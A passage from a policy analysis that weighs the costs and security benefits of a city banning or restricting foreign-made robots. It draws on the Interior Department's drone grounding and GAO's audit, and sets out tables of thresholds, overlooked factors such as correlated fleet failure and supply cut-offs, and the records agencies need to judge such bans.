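| Fall in yearly risk | 1 percentage point | 0.1 point | $340 million |
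| Fall in yearly risk | 1 percentage point | 5 points, from a higher starting risk | $6.8 million |

Interior's experience narrows the range for the first two inputs. A city that needs specialised robots can expect a ratio near the low end, and four years of reduced service is a realistic estimate, since the department's flights were still well below their old level in the fourth year after its order. The drone record does not narrow the range for the third input, the fall in risk, which is both the least known and the one that affects the answer most. An official who defends a ban should therefore state a figure for it. Officials who rely on classified evidence could publish their estimate without publishing the evidence.

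### Milder rules for the same city

If the law bars only new purchases, the city keeps its old robots until they wear out and has time to order replacements, so it loses no service. Over the first five years, half the fleet is compliant on average, so the city pays half the price premium, or $65,000 a year. If risk falls in proportion to the number of foreign robots, the city also gets half the security benefit.

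The city could also keep its robots on a closed network and pay outsiders to test them. Suppose this costs $1,000 a robot each year and removes half the risk that the ban would remove.

| Rule, over the first five years | Extra cost a year | Fall in yearly risk | Incident cost at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground the whole fleet | $340,000 | 1 point | $34 million |
| Bar new purchases | $65,000 | 0.5 point | $13 million |
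| Technical controls | $50,000 | 0.5 point | $10 million |
| Bar new purchases, with controls on the old robots | $90,000 | 0.75 point | $12 million |

Comparing each rule with doing nothing makes grounding the fleet look more worthwhile than it is. Once the city has technical controls, grounding costs another $290,000 a year and lowers the risk by another half a percentage point, so it pays only if an incident would cost at least $58 million. Compared with the combined rule in the last row, that threshold is $100 million. The purchase ban and the grounding leave the city with the same fleet after five years, so the extra money buys only earlier protection.

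The result could change if an attacker needs just one foreign robot to get into the city's network. The risk would then stay near 2% until the last old robot retired, so a purchase ban would add almost no security for five years. The city would have a much better case for grounding the robots or taking them off the network.

The FCC's July 2026 listing is milder than any rule in the table except technical controls. DLA Piper notes that approved foreign models remain on sale, so the city could keep buying the robots it already uses. It would pay almost nothing extra at first, and its risk would hardly fall. The formula is of little use for judging such a rule until the approved models become obsolete or the FCC stops their sale.

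### What the formula leaves out

#### A whole fleet failing at once

*L* has to be the cost of losing the whole fleet, because a single failure could affect every robot at once. Analysts often estimate the risk for one machine and multiply it by the size of the fleet, but the same average loss can come from very different risks. If each of the 50 robots has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hijacked in a year, the city loses one robot a century on average, which is a nuisance. If one bad software update would take over all 50, a 1 in 5,000 chance of that update in a year gives the same average, but the result could be a disaster. The flaw that researchers found in Unitree's robots could spread from one robot to the next, so it is closer to the second case. Even the cost of losing the fleet leaves out other cities that own the same model and would need the same repair crews in the same week.

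American replacements can fail together too. One American model, Skydio's X10, flew 61% of the Interior Department's drone flights in fiscal 2025, so a serious fault in it could have stopped most of the department's flying. A ban that leaves buyers with a single supplier may lower the chance of a hostile attack but raise the damage from an ordinary fault.

#### A supplier cut off in wartime

The formula is hard to apply to a supply cut-off, which officials cited alongside hacking. We cannot estimate its probability from past years, because a government would choose when to impose it, probably during a crisis, when robots would be most useful and hardest to replace.

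For a single city, though, the supply argument for grounding is weak. Suppose a cut-off would halve the fleet's work for two years. That would cost the city $550,000 in lost service and added danger, which is also what grounding the fleet would cost on those assumptions. By grounding it now, the city would accept a certain loss to avoid an equal one that might never happen. It would also need replacements that don't depend on Chinese magnets or batteries, or the cut-off would stop those too.

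The argument is stronger for the country as a whole. The army and industry would need robots during a war, so factories that can make them then may be worth far more than the robots any city owns. A national estimate should include that value, but multiplying a one-year probability by an average loss will not capture it well.

#### Benefits that users pay for

The city pays $13,000 more for each compliant robot, or $650,000 for the fleet, and the money goes to an American maker. If an analyst counts the $650,000 as both a cost to the city and a benefit to industry, the two cancel out, and the same method would make any ban appear to cost nothing.

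Most of the premium is probably a real cost, because the maker spends it on workers and parts that could have produced something else. Any extra profit in it is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. In Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to keep transfers out of the totals and to report separately who gains and who loses. A true industrial benefit would be something the country doesn't already have, such as lower prices later or a factory that could expand in a war. Even then, the city would be paying for a benefit that goes to others, so *B* can be positive for the country but zero for the city council voting on the budget.

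### The records to keep

A city can't tell whether a ban worked just because it has gone several years without an incident. With the risks assumed above, it has a 90% chance of five years without one if it keeps its foreign robots, and a 95% chance if it stops using them. Distinguishing a 2% yearly risk from a 1% risk with reasonable confidence would take about 2,300 city-years with a ban and as many without one, such as ten years of records from 230 cities in each group. Agencies therefore need to pool their records and also count security flaws and near misses, which are more common than actual incidents.

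GAO's audit of Interior is a guide to which records matter. The auditors had figures for purchases, prices and flights, but only interviews and documents for cancelled work and added danger, so they could describe individual cases of these but not total them.

| What to record | Term it informs | What happened with drones |
|---|---|---|
| Price, equipment and purchase date of every machine | Replacement cost | GAO had prices, but the average mixed cheap camera drones with specialised ones |
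| Hours of work by task and month | Lost service | GAO published flights by year, and a practice flight counted as much as a survey |
| Requests that staff refused, or met another way, with the cost | Lost service | Officials recalled examples |
| Hours that people spent in dangerous places instead, with injuries and near misses | Added danger | GAO published no count of the extra helicopter hours |
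| Crashes and faults per hour of use, old and new models | Lost service and added danger | Officials described propeller failures; Orlando police gave crashes without flight counts |
| Security flaws, unexplained connections and break-ins, in foreign and domestic models | Fall in risk | Interior reported no known data compromise, but had few compliant drones for comparison |
| Where each machine worked and what it recorded | Cost of an incident | Interior classed its flights by the sensitivity of the setting |
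| Delivery times, spare parts in stock and where key parts come from | Supply cut-off | GAO counted 46 of 98 ordered drones delivered |

Agencies should start these records at least two years before a ban takes effect. GAO had flight data from fiscal 2017, three years before the grounding, so it could show that Interior's flying had been growing. The records should also cover partners. GAO counted only flights that the bureaus controlled, so a university that abandoned a project doesn't appear in its counts.

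Even with good records, an agency can't separate the effects of a ban from those of everything else that happens at the same time. Interior stopped all its non-emergency flights on the same day, and the pandemic began a few months later. An agency could avoid this by taking its robots out of use in stages. It would start with the most sensitive sites, where waiting is most dangerous, and draw lots to decide when each of the remaining units has to stop. The units still waiting would then show what would have happened without the ban, even in a year when something else went wrong.
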